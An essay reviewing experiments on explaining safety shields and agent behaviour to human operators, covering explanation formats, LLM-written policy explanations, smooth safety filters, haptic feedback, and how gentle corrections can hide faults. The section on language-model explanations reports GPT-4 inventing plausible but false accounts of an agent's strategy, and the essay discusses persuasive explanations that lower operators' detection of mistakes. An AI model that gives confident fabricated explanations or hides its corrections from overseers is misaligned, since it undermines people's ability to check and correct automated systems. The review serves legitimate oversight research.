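*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared rule-based and example-based explanations in an experiment. Healthy volunteers imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and chose an insulin dose with advice from a fictitious system that followed a few fixed rules. One group saw only the advice. A second group also saw a rule, for instance that the system advises a lower dose because it is below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30. A third group saw the advice with two past situations, for instance that yesterday it was 7 degrees and the same advice proved correct, and that two months ago it was 31 degrees and a normal dose proved correct. A shield could produce similar rules from its decision tree, and similar examples from the nearest cases on either side of its boundary.

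In the first of two experiments, 45 people practised on 18 situations, then predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and picked which of three factors had decided it. People who had seen rules picked the right factor significantly more often than those who had seen the other kind of explanation or none. Without explanations, people were right nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the task was fairly intuitive. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved predictions of the advice.

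The people given rules also rated their own understanding higher than those given no explanation did. These ratings did not correlate significantly with scores on either test of understanding.

This suggests that a rule explaining a shield's block would help an operator see that distance, not speed, led to it, but might not help them predict the next block. The insulin system had a separate rule for each of six factors, so a person who had read the rule for temperature still wouldn't know the rule for sleep. A shield that depends mainly on one variable may be easier to learn.

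The second experiment tested how 45 other people responded to advice that was wrong a third of the time. Some of the system's thresholds were wrong. For example, the dose should have been higher above 26 °C, but the system raised it only above 31 °C. During practice, people learned after each decision whether it had been correct, so they could work out where the system went wrong. In the test that followed, both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often than no explanation did (p < 0.001 for examples and p = 0.049 for rules). Neither significantly increased the number of correct decisions.

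van der Waa and colleagues conclude that the explanations persuaded people to follow even incorrect advice. This is plausible, but they counted all the advice that people followed together, whether it was right or wrong. Suppose the advice is right in 20 of 30 situations and there are two doses to choose from. A person who follows two more pieces of right advice and one more piece of wrong advice has followed three more in total, but has made only one more correct decision. A person who follows three more pieces of right advice has made three more. The results look more like the first pattern, though with about 15 people per group they can't settle it.

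The examples also made the system look more accurate than it was. In both past situations its advice had proved correct, although it was wrong a third of the time. A program that explains blocked actions only by showing past crashes would create the same impression.

### One case or two?

*Cases are King*, a 2023 study by Gates, Leake and Wilkerson at Indiana University, tested several ways of presenting past cases. A program predicted whether someone leaving a pub was over the alcohol limit for driving, and explained the prediction by showing the most similar person in its records. It showed this case either alone or with a table of similarities and differences, the same comparison in text, or a counterexample, the most similar person on the other side of the limit. The 89 participants, most of whom had a background in science or engineering, each rated 12 explanations on a scale from 1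 to 5.

People found explanations with the counterexample less informative and less convincing than explanations with the table, and said they would trust the program less in future. These ratings were about 0.3 to 0.4 points lower. It made no significant difference whether the program found the case from a completed form or through a series of questions.

Gates and colleagues describe the counterexample as detrimental, but their set-up makes this doubtful. They deliberately chose cases so that about half of the predictions were wrong, and they didn't tell the participants. A counterexample that makes people trust such a program less may be helping them. The participants never had to decide whether a prediction was correct, so the ratings can't show whether the counterexample improved their judgement. According to the paper's summary of earlier work, Doyle and colleagues found in 2006 that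 counterexamples had little effect overall but were useful when people considered a recommendation incorrect.

The same uncertainty applies to showing an operator the nearest state in which a shield would have allowed the action. People may like that explanation less than an example of a single crash, but it may still make them better at noticing a needless block. The summary also mentions a 2003 study in which people found cases decisively more convincing than rules, but the study measured only how convincing they were.

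### Finding the cause of a failure

Studies of learning agents are more relevant here, although these agents had no safety layer. The randomized trial in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* tested whether people could find out why an agent had failed. Its agents made coffee in a simulated kitchen by following fictional recipes, some of which called for lava. The researchers made the agents fail by removing, moving or obstructing an object.

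All participants watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated image next to each snapshot, showing the situation in which the agent would have acted correctly. Participants had to choose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right one time in 16.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with the extra images | Correct without them |
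|---|---|---|
| Removed an inessential object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The difference was statistically significant in every scenario, which makes this the clearest benefit in any of these studies. Both groups took a little over three and a half minutes per scenario, and the group with images reported less mental effort.

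The task was unusually well suited to this explanation because the researchers trained the agents in a kitchen that never changed, so that any change would confuse them. The generated image therefore showed roughly the familiar kitchen, and people could look for what had changed. An agent trained in many kitchens would have no single expected scene to display.

The explanation group was also more satisfied and more trusting (p = 0.034 for trust). At least one statement in the trust survey was about "the tool", so some people may have rated the failure reports rather than the agent. If they were rating the agent, the images raised trust in an agent they had just seen fail four times. Every scenario was a failure, so the trial can't show whether people would have trusted a working agent more than a broken one.

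A shield could generate a similar image, showing the nearest situation in which it would have allowed the action. If the only difference in that image were a missing obstacle, and the operator could see that no obstacle was there, the shield probably blocked the action because of a sensor error. Such an image would suit a developer with a few minutes to study it, but nobody in the trial had to act while the agent was running.

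### Explanations in fluent language

A language model can turn almost any data about an agent into readable sentences. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether such sentences help people predict an agent's next move. Their program trains a decision tree to imitate the agent. For each action, it gives the language model the tests in the tree that led to that action, and the model writes an explanation.

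The participants, 29 university students, watched part of a simulated search-and-rescue mission and predicted what an agent would do next. They then read an explanation and predicted again. The explanations came from the method just described, a language model that was given only samples of the agent's behaviour, a fixed template that put the tree's tests into words, or a human expert.

The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high with the tree-based explanations as with no explanation, an increase that would raise an accuracy of 50% to 80%. They were also 14 times as high as with the explanations from behaviour samples and 18 times as high as with the template. The two weaker explanations therefore seem to have made predictions less accurate than no explanation did, though Zhang and colleagues don't report that comparison. The odds didn't differ significantly between the tree-based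 explanations and the human expert's.

People always made their first prediction without an explanation, so part of the improvement may come from having a second try. That can't account for the difference between the tree-based explanations and the other two, because people had a second try with every kind of explanation.

People's preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped. Participants showed no significant preference for the tree-based explanations over those from behaviour samples, despite the large difference in accuracy. In interviews, some acknowledged that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of another agent. Participants did prefer the human expert's explanations, even though these had not led to significantly better predictions.

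Participants also had to mark anything in an explanation that was false or illogical. What they marked had no significant relationship to what was actually false, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect false content. Their data are too imprecise to support this firmly. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 0.26 to 10, so people might not notice false content at all, or they might be good at spotting it.

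A language model can give a false explanation because it fills gaps with what seems likely. The mission's usual purpose is to rescue people, but some test agents explored every room before clearing any rubble. When one of these explorers made a move that a rescuer could also have made, GPT-4 identified its strategy in 18 of 20 cases if given the decision tree's tests, but in none of 20 if given samples of behaviour. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones may guess less readily.

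Explanations of a shield's decisions could mislead people in a similar way. If a car's shield blocks acceleration because the car is at its maximum speed, a language model told only that the shield prevents collisions may give the vehicle in front as the reason. That explanation would sound reasonable, and a busy operator might not check it. Giving the model the tests from the shield's decision tree should reduce this risk, although a program would still have to check the finished explanation against those tests.

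### Which runs should people see?

Viewers have to interpret video clips of an agent themselves, so it matters a lot who chooses the clips. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users choose their own. A user picks conditions from menus, such as the car starting in lane 1 behind another car and ending in lane 4. The program translates these choices into temporal logic and searches a library of recorded runs for matching clips.

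Most people could learn to use it. In a test with 38 participants from a paid study website, about 90% gave the right answer to four of the six questions about what a query meant or which query matched a clip, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" and from ignoring conditions that applied to the middle of a clip.

The second study was about finding a fault. The researchers built a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and then tried to crash into other cars. Thirteen graduate students had to find this trigger. Eight of them used queries, and five watched a fixed selection of 40 important moments, which they could only step through. The highest score was 3, for naming the exact trigger:

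| Group | Average score for first ideas | Average score for final answer | Exact final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1.0 | 1.88 | 4 of 8 |
| Fixed selection | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

Too few people took part for a statistical test, and the group with the fixed selection had started with better guesses. Part of that group's decline comes from the scoring, because a first answer could earn 2 points for naming the trigger among several possibilities, but the final answer had to be a single one. How the groups worked is more informative than their scores. Six of the eight people who could make queries revised their ideas, because they could ask for clips that might prove them wrong. One person in the other group complained that 100 more videos of the same behaviour would not help, "because I need to refute".

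Users can keep a mistaken idea even after making queries. One user became more confident in an answer that was only partly right, which Amitai and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. The method also takes time, since people watched 30 clips on average in the last part of the task. The method would suit a developer who wants to know when a shield intervenes, but clips recorded with the shield on can't show what the blocked actions would have led to.

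In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had a program choose the clips and tested how much the choice matters. Each of 280 participants corrected an agent's moves on a grid with coloured balls and lava, and the agent then received a new policy that agreed better with the corrections. The new policy didn't always perform better overall. In a group that received every update automatically, 65% of the updates raised the agent's average score over 18 maps.

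Participants in three other groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose one. The first group saw the policies on the map where participants had made their corrections, the second on a random map, and the third on the map where the two policies' scores differed most. The choice of map mattered most when an update had made the agent worse overall. In those cases, people who saw the map with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the map where they had made their corrections.

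That second figure is lower than random guessing would give. The people in that group saw an accurate recording, but an update can improve play on one map and damage it on most others. They were more accurate than the third group at judging which policy was better on the map they had corrected, choosing correctly after 89.8% of the beneficial updates compared with 77.7%. A truthful demonstration can thus still lead people to the wrong general conclusion. The groups were about equally satisfied with their explanations, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

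The same method could help a developer compare two versions of a shield by finding the situation where their decisions have the most different consequences. But the program has to calculate both policies' scores on every map before it can choose a map. It could then just report which policy scored higher on average, and Solomon and colleagues did not test whether people learn anything more from a demonstration.

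### Explanations during the task

In all of these experiments, people could stop and think. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested explanations while people were busy playing a fast cooking game together with a learned agent. At every step, one part of the agent picks a subtask, such as putting an onion in a pot, and another part carries it out.

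Showing people every subtask the agent chose overwhelmed them in a pilot test. The final version gave explanations only at certain moments, such as when the person was in the agent's way or the agent switched to a new subtask, and waited at least six seconds between messages. Fourteen people saw each message as text for four seconds, ten heard the messages spoken, and fourteen received none.

The explanations produced no significant benefit. Players without them averaged 125 points and players with them 114 (p = 0.136), and the two groups did not differ significantly in mental workload or in how they rated the collaboration. Players with spoken messages improved by 11.2 points per round, compared with 8.0 for text and 5.4 for no messages, but this difference could also easily be due to chance. Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that 38 participants were too few to detect effects of the size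 they observed. Most participants were also experienced gamers, who may need less help.

Several people in the text group, but nobody in the audio group, reported that they hadn't noticed the explanations until later rounds. An operator watching a robot could likewise miss a written reason for a block. A spoken reason is harder to miss, but also harder to ignore.

The agent sometimes changed its subtask halfway through, so its actions no longer matched the message. A message about an intervention the shield has already made would avoid this, because that decision can no longer change. The messages in the game also described only what the agent planned to do next, without giving reasons, so the experiment doesn't show whether a short reason for a block would be worth the interruption.

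### Better judgement or more persuasion?

Researchers have long disagreed about how explanations affect trust. Some argue that an explanation lets people check a system's reasoning, so they rely on it more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Others argue that people take being given an explanation as a sign of competence, and so rely on the system more whether it is right or wrong. Solomon and colleagues cite research on automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, as a reason to expect this indiscriminate reliance. The insulin experiment fits that view, but the results on policy updates show that the right demonstration can help people rely on a system more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

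The two results need not conflict, because the explanations contained different information. An explanation's usefulness depends on whether it looks different when the system is wrong. The insulin system's rule looked equally sensible whether its advice was right or wrong, so only someone who had already learned the correct threshold could object to it. On the map with the largest difference, people could see that one policy did worse.

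Whether an explanation helps people notice a shield's mistake depends on the kind of mistake. If a faulty sensor reports an obstacle that isn't there, anyone who can see the empty floor can tell that the rule "the obstacle is less than 5 m away" is wrongly applied. If the world model overstates how slippery the floor is, the rule and the execution tree would look normal, and a well-drawn picture of a likely crash could make an operator more certain that the block was justified. A past case might help if it came with the number of similar runs that had ended safely.

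An experiment can distinguish better judgement from persuasion only if the system is sometimes wrong, the researchers know when, and they measure what people do separately for when it is right and when it is wrong. Solomon and colleagues met all three conditions. van der Waa and colleagues met the first two and could have met the third with the data they had. Gates and colleagues included wrong predictions but collected only ratings.

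The study suggested earlier, in which operators accept or override a shield's blocks, could meet them as follows.

1. Run a shielded robot in a simulator whose true behaviour differs from the shield's world model in known ways. For each block, calculate the true risk of the blocked action. The block is justified if this risk is above the threshold, and mistaken otherwise.
2. Include mistakes that an operator could discover by looking at the scene, such as the obstacle that isn't there, and mistakes that nobody could see, such as the wrong slipperiness.
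3. Let operators practise with feedback, so that they know the shield can be wrong.
4. Assign them at random to groups that receive a rule, a past case, a predicted consequence, or only the notice that the shield has blocked the action. Give one more group explanations in the usual format that belong to other blocks.
5. Have operators accept or override each block within a time limit while they also attend to a second task, and record how well they do at that task.

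Including a group with wrong explanations would show how much the format persuades people regardless of its content. If these operators accepted blocks as readily as those given correct explanations, the content would have little effect on acceptance. The second task would measure how much attention it takes to read or listen to an explanation.

Invented results for 100 blocks, of which 80 are justified and 20 are mistaken, show how persuasion could pass for understanding:

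| Explanation | Blocks accepted | Justified blocks accepted | Mistaken blocks overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 |
| Persuasive | 92 | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |
| Informative | 72 | 68 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 84 |

The persuasive explanation increases correct decisions from 74 to 80, but people catch fewer of the shield's mistakes than they would with no explanation.

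Such a study would need more people than most of the experiments described here. If each person judged one mistaken block, the study would need about 90 people per group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference when overrides rise from 50% to 70%. Showing each person several mistaken blocks would reduce that number, but if mistakes were too common, operators would become more suspicious of the shield than they would be of a real one.

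A persuasive explanation can be safer than an informative one. In the table, operators override 12 justified blocks with the informative explanation and 4 with the persuasive one. If overriding a justified block does ten times as much harm as accepting a mistaken one, the persuasive explanation does less total harm (56 compared with 124). But operators given the persuasive explanation would challenge only 4 of the 20 mistaken blocks, so a developer who relied on their overrides to find errors in the world model would have much less evidence.

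## Can the way a safety layer intervenes reduce the need for explanation?

The experiments described so far varied the explanation and kept the machine's behaviour the same. A designer could instead change the intervention so that it surprises people less and needs less explanation. A full comparison would test the ordinary and improved interventions, each with and without explanations. Three experiments allow some comparison, but only the first tested all four combinations.

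### A robot that follows people's preferences

*Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2023) describes a shield that accounts for people's preferences as well as safety. A robot had to learn a route across a grid. Participants placed the goal and the obstacles, and chose one of four preferences: pass obstacles clockwise, pass them anticlockwise, keep to the north or keep to the south. The method, called preference shielding, has three steps for each move.

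1. If the robot has chosen an unsafe action, the shield replaces it with a safe one picked at random.
2. The shield looks up the action that fits the person's preference. If this action is safe and the robot expects at least as much reward from it as from the current choice, the shield substitutes it.
3. If the shield has changed the action, or could not follow the preference, the robot gives a short explanation by contrast, of the form "the robot chose this because if it had chosen that …".

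The second step never sacrifices reward by the robot's own estimates. When the robot picks the action with the highest estimated value, a preference can change the choice only if several actions tie. Preferences therefore matter most early in training, when the robot explores and its estimates for many actions are similar. They can still slow learning. The robot gathered reward more slowly with "anticlockwise" and "south", which led it away from good routes, and faster with the other two.

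Each of the 26 participants saw the robot learn in all four conditions and rated its legibility, predictability and expectability from 1 to 7. Legibility is how well people understood why the robot moved as it did, predictability is how well they understood what it would do next, and expectability is how closely its behavior matched what they expected. The table gives the p-value where the first condition scored significantly higher than the second, and a dash where the difference was not significant.

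| Comparison | Legibility | Predictability | Expectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences alone vs neither | – | – | – |
| Explanations alone vs neither | – | – | – |
| Preferences alone vs explanations alone | 0.017 | – | – |
| Both vs neither | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Both vs preferences alone | – | – | 0.037 |
| Both vs explanations alone | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Combining preferences with explanations did best, but neither helped significantly by itself. Once the robot followed people's preferences, adding explanations raised only the rating for expectability, not the one for understanding why the robot moved as it did. Even that result is weak, because it would not pass a strict correction for multiple testing, which would require a p-value below about 0.008 with six comparisons for each quality. The advantage of preferences alone over explanations alone would not pass either.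 With 26 people, the study could also have missed small benefits.

Explanations alone may have done poorly for a reason that doesn't apply to most safety layers. Participants had to state a preference in every condition, including the two in which the robot ignored it. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest that people may have felt ignored when the robot gave them explanations but disregarded their wishes. An operator who never expressed a preference would not feel ignored in this way.

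Like those in other studies, these ratings don't show whether people understood the robot. Someone who asked it to keep north and saw it go north may feel they know why, without knowing anything about the safety rule. The journal version, *What is behind the curtain?* (2025), also reports a study with 26 participants and reaches the same conclusions.

### A filter that corrects early and gently

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared two safety filters that corrected people driving a simulated racing car. Both filters use a neural network to estimate the car's safety margin, which is the closest the car would come to the edge of the track or to another car if it were driven as safely as possible from now on. When the margin reaches 0, an accident is only just avoidable.

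The last-moment filter leaves the driver alone until the margin reaches 0, then hands full control to an emergency driving policy. The smooth filter limits how quickly the driver can use up the margin:

margin after the action ≥ 0.7 × present margin

The filter applies this rule 30 times a second. If the margin is 10 m, the next action must leave at least 7 m, and the one after that at least 4.9 m. The allowed drop is large when the car is far from danger and gets smaller as the margin shrinks, so corrections can begin before the last moment.

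The filter also keeps each correction small. It tries 2,000 commands on a straight line between what the driver is doing and what the emergency policy would do, and picks the acceptable one nearest to the driver's. For example, if the driver isn't braking and the emergency policy would brake fully, the filter brakes at 20% when that is the least braking that satisfies the rule.

Of the 83 participants, 29 drove with the smooth filter, 29 with the last-moment filter and 25 with none. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in their assigned condition, and another five without help. They all knew they might receive help in the second session.

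The smooth filter reduced failures almost to zero. Drivers who used it left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers, but did not have significantly fewer collisions. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety. Drivers with the smooth filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-moment filter, and about as much in control as those with no filter. They were also more satisfied than both other groups.

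The smooth filter achieved this even though it altered the driver's commands during 30.3% of the session, compared with 19.7% for the last-moment filter. Its corrections were smaller on average (0.184 compared with 0.305 on the paper's scale). People evidently didn't judge their control by how often the filter intervened. The filters differ both in when they start to act and in how closely they follow the driver's command, so the study can't show which difference mattered more.

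The study also can't show that smoothness makes explanations unnecessary, because every group that drove with either filter also saw an explanation. Arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of each correction. Their length was proportional to the correction, so the smooth filter's arrows would often have been shorter and easier to overlook.

The ratings closest to measuring puzzlement were less favourable than those for control. Participants rated whether the assistant's actions made sense to them and whether they sometimes couldn't work out why it was acting, and Oh and colleagues report no significant difference between the groups on this measure. Drivers with the last-moment filter did rate their assistant as significantly less predictable than the unassisted group did, but the unassisted group was rating an assistant it did not have. The result is also weak evidence because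 the two statements that make up the predictability rating were barely related (Cronbach's alpha of 0.175, where 0.7 is the usual minimum).

In this experiment, the filter corrected a person's own actions. A driver who turns the wheel left and feels the car go straight can notice the correction because they know what they intended. The study's main finding doesn't apply to someone watching a learning agent, because they aren't in control to begin with. A gentle correction would spare the observer an alarming swerve, but it would also look just like the agent's own driving, so they would need a display of the agent's proposed action to notice the correction.

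In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026), ten people steered a robot arm in virtual reality. A program blended their commands with its own, and a filter then adjusted the result to avoid collisions. With this filter, participants reported more safety and trust and less interference, but they too were partly judging what happened to their own commands, so the same caution applies.

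### A force on the control stick

An older experiment kept the intervention and let people feel it. In *Haptic Feedback Improves Human-Robot Agreement and User Satisfaction in Shared-Autonomy Teleoperation* (Zhang, Tron and Khurshid, 2021), 12 people flew a simulated drone through a forest to photograph four targets. A safety layer calculated the safe command closest to the pilot's, and a motor in the control stick could push the pilot's hand:

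force = constant × (safe command − pilot's command)

If the pilot asks for 3 units of forward acceleration and only 1 is safe, the stick pushes back with a force proportional to 2. If the pilot asks for 1, the push disappears. From the force, the pilot can tell in which direction and by how much the command exceeds what is safe, but not which tree is in the way. The force serves as an explanation that needs no reading, unlike the text messages that some players of the cooking game overlooked.

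Each pilot flew four times in each of four conditions:

| Condition | Command sent to the drone | Failed flights |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | the pilot's | 26 of 48 |
| Force only | the pilot's | 8 of 48 |
| Safety layer only | the safe one | 0 of 48 |
| Safety layer and force | the safe one | 0 of 48 |

The force made crashes much rarer even when pilots could overrule it, but only the safety layer prevented all of them. Adding the force to the safety layer brought the pilots' commands significantly closer to the safe ones. Pilots ranked this combination first for awareness of the drone's surroundings, immersion and overall preference. For awareness, they ranked the force alone second, ahead of the safety layer alone.

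The closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean that pilots understood the safety layer better. The position of the stick is the pilot's command, and the force pushes the stick towards the safe command. A pilot who let the stick move would agree with the safety layer more without learning anything about it. The researchers could have tested this by switching the force off afterwards and checking whether the agreement lasted. Pilots' ratings of how well the drone's motion matched their intentions did not differ significantly between conditions. Pilots had to work out what the force meant, because the instructions mentioned only that they might feel one.

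Zhang and Tron later developed the method further. In *Safe and Stable Teleoperation of Quadrotor UAVs under Haptic Shared Autonomy* (2024), they limited the force to keep the pilot and drone stable as a combined system, and tested the method on a physical drone. In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026), people demonstrate how they would like the force to respond, and the program adjusts its safety parameters to match. This may make the force a poorer warning, since a person who dislikes strong pushes could teach the system to give weaker ones.

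Someone watching a learning agent isn't steering it, so force feedback could only inform them. A vibration could indicate the size of a correction, but pushing the observer's hand wouldn't change what the agent does.

### What a smooth correction can hide

A correction that nobody notices is comfortable for passengers, but it can hide a fault from the people who maintain the car. Suppose a loose camera makes the agent steer too far to the right. The safety layer corrects the steering by 1° in the first week, 3° in the second and 6° in the third, and the car follows the same path every time. Anyone watching would conclude that nothing had changed, although the fault had grown sixfold. A last-moment filter would have let the car drift towards the kerb and then jerked it back, which would at least have prompted someone to look for the cause.

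The concern is older than learned safety layers. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, discussed how automating industrial processes can expand the human operator's problems instead of removing them. A later commentary, also called *Ironies of automation* (2020), quotes her point that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects, so no trend becomes visible. Norman blamed inadequate feedback for the difficulties people face when a situation exceeds what the automation can handle.

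When a safety layer adapts to people, the adaptation can mask the layer's own faults. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, consider systems that adjust their assistance to the pilot's workload. Faulty assistance changes the flight and therefore the workload, and the system may then treat the altered workload as normal and keep allowing the faulty assistance. They prevent this by simulating the same pilot and aircraft without assistance and limiting how far the assisted flight may depart from the unassisted one. They tested the method in simulations of an F-16, without human participants. A developer could use a similar comparison to show what an agent would have done without its safety layer, if the simulation was accurate.

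None of the three experiments with people measured the harm of hiding corrections. Angelopoulos and colleagues did not ask whether participants noticed the replaced moves. Zhang, Tron and Khurshid made corrections easier to feel, but did not test whether pilots could detect a faulty safety layer. Oh and colleagues came closest, because they used a third session to check for over-reliance. After the filters were switched off, average lap times increased in both filter groups, while the unassisted group kept improving. The differences were not significant, and lap times reflect driving skill, not the ability to find a fault.

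A direct test could run each of the two racing filters with and without arrows while people watch a learning agent whose steering slowly deteriorates. The researchers would record how large the fault had become when people reported it. If people with the smooth filter and no arrows reported it much later than the others, that delay would be a drawback of the smoother ride.

A safety layer can correct actions gently and still keep the corrections visible to developers. A program can compare the proposed and executed actions in the layer's log and alert a developer when the corrections grow. In the example of the loose camera, the passengers would notice nothing, but the developer would see corrections of 1°, 3° and 6°. The log would show that something was wrong with the steering, but the developer would still have to trace the problem to the camera.
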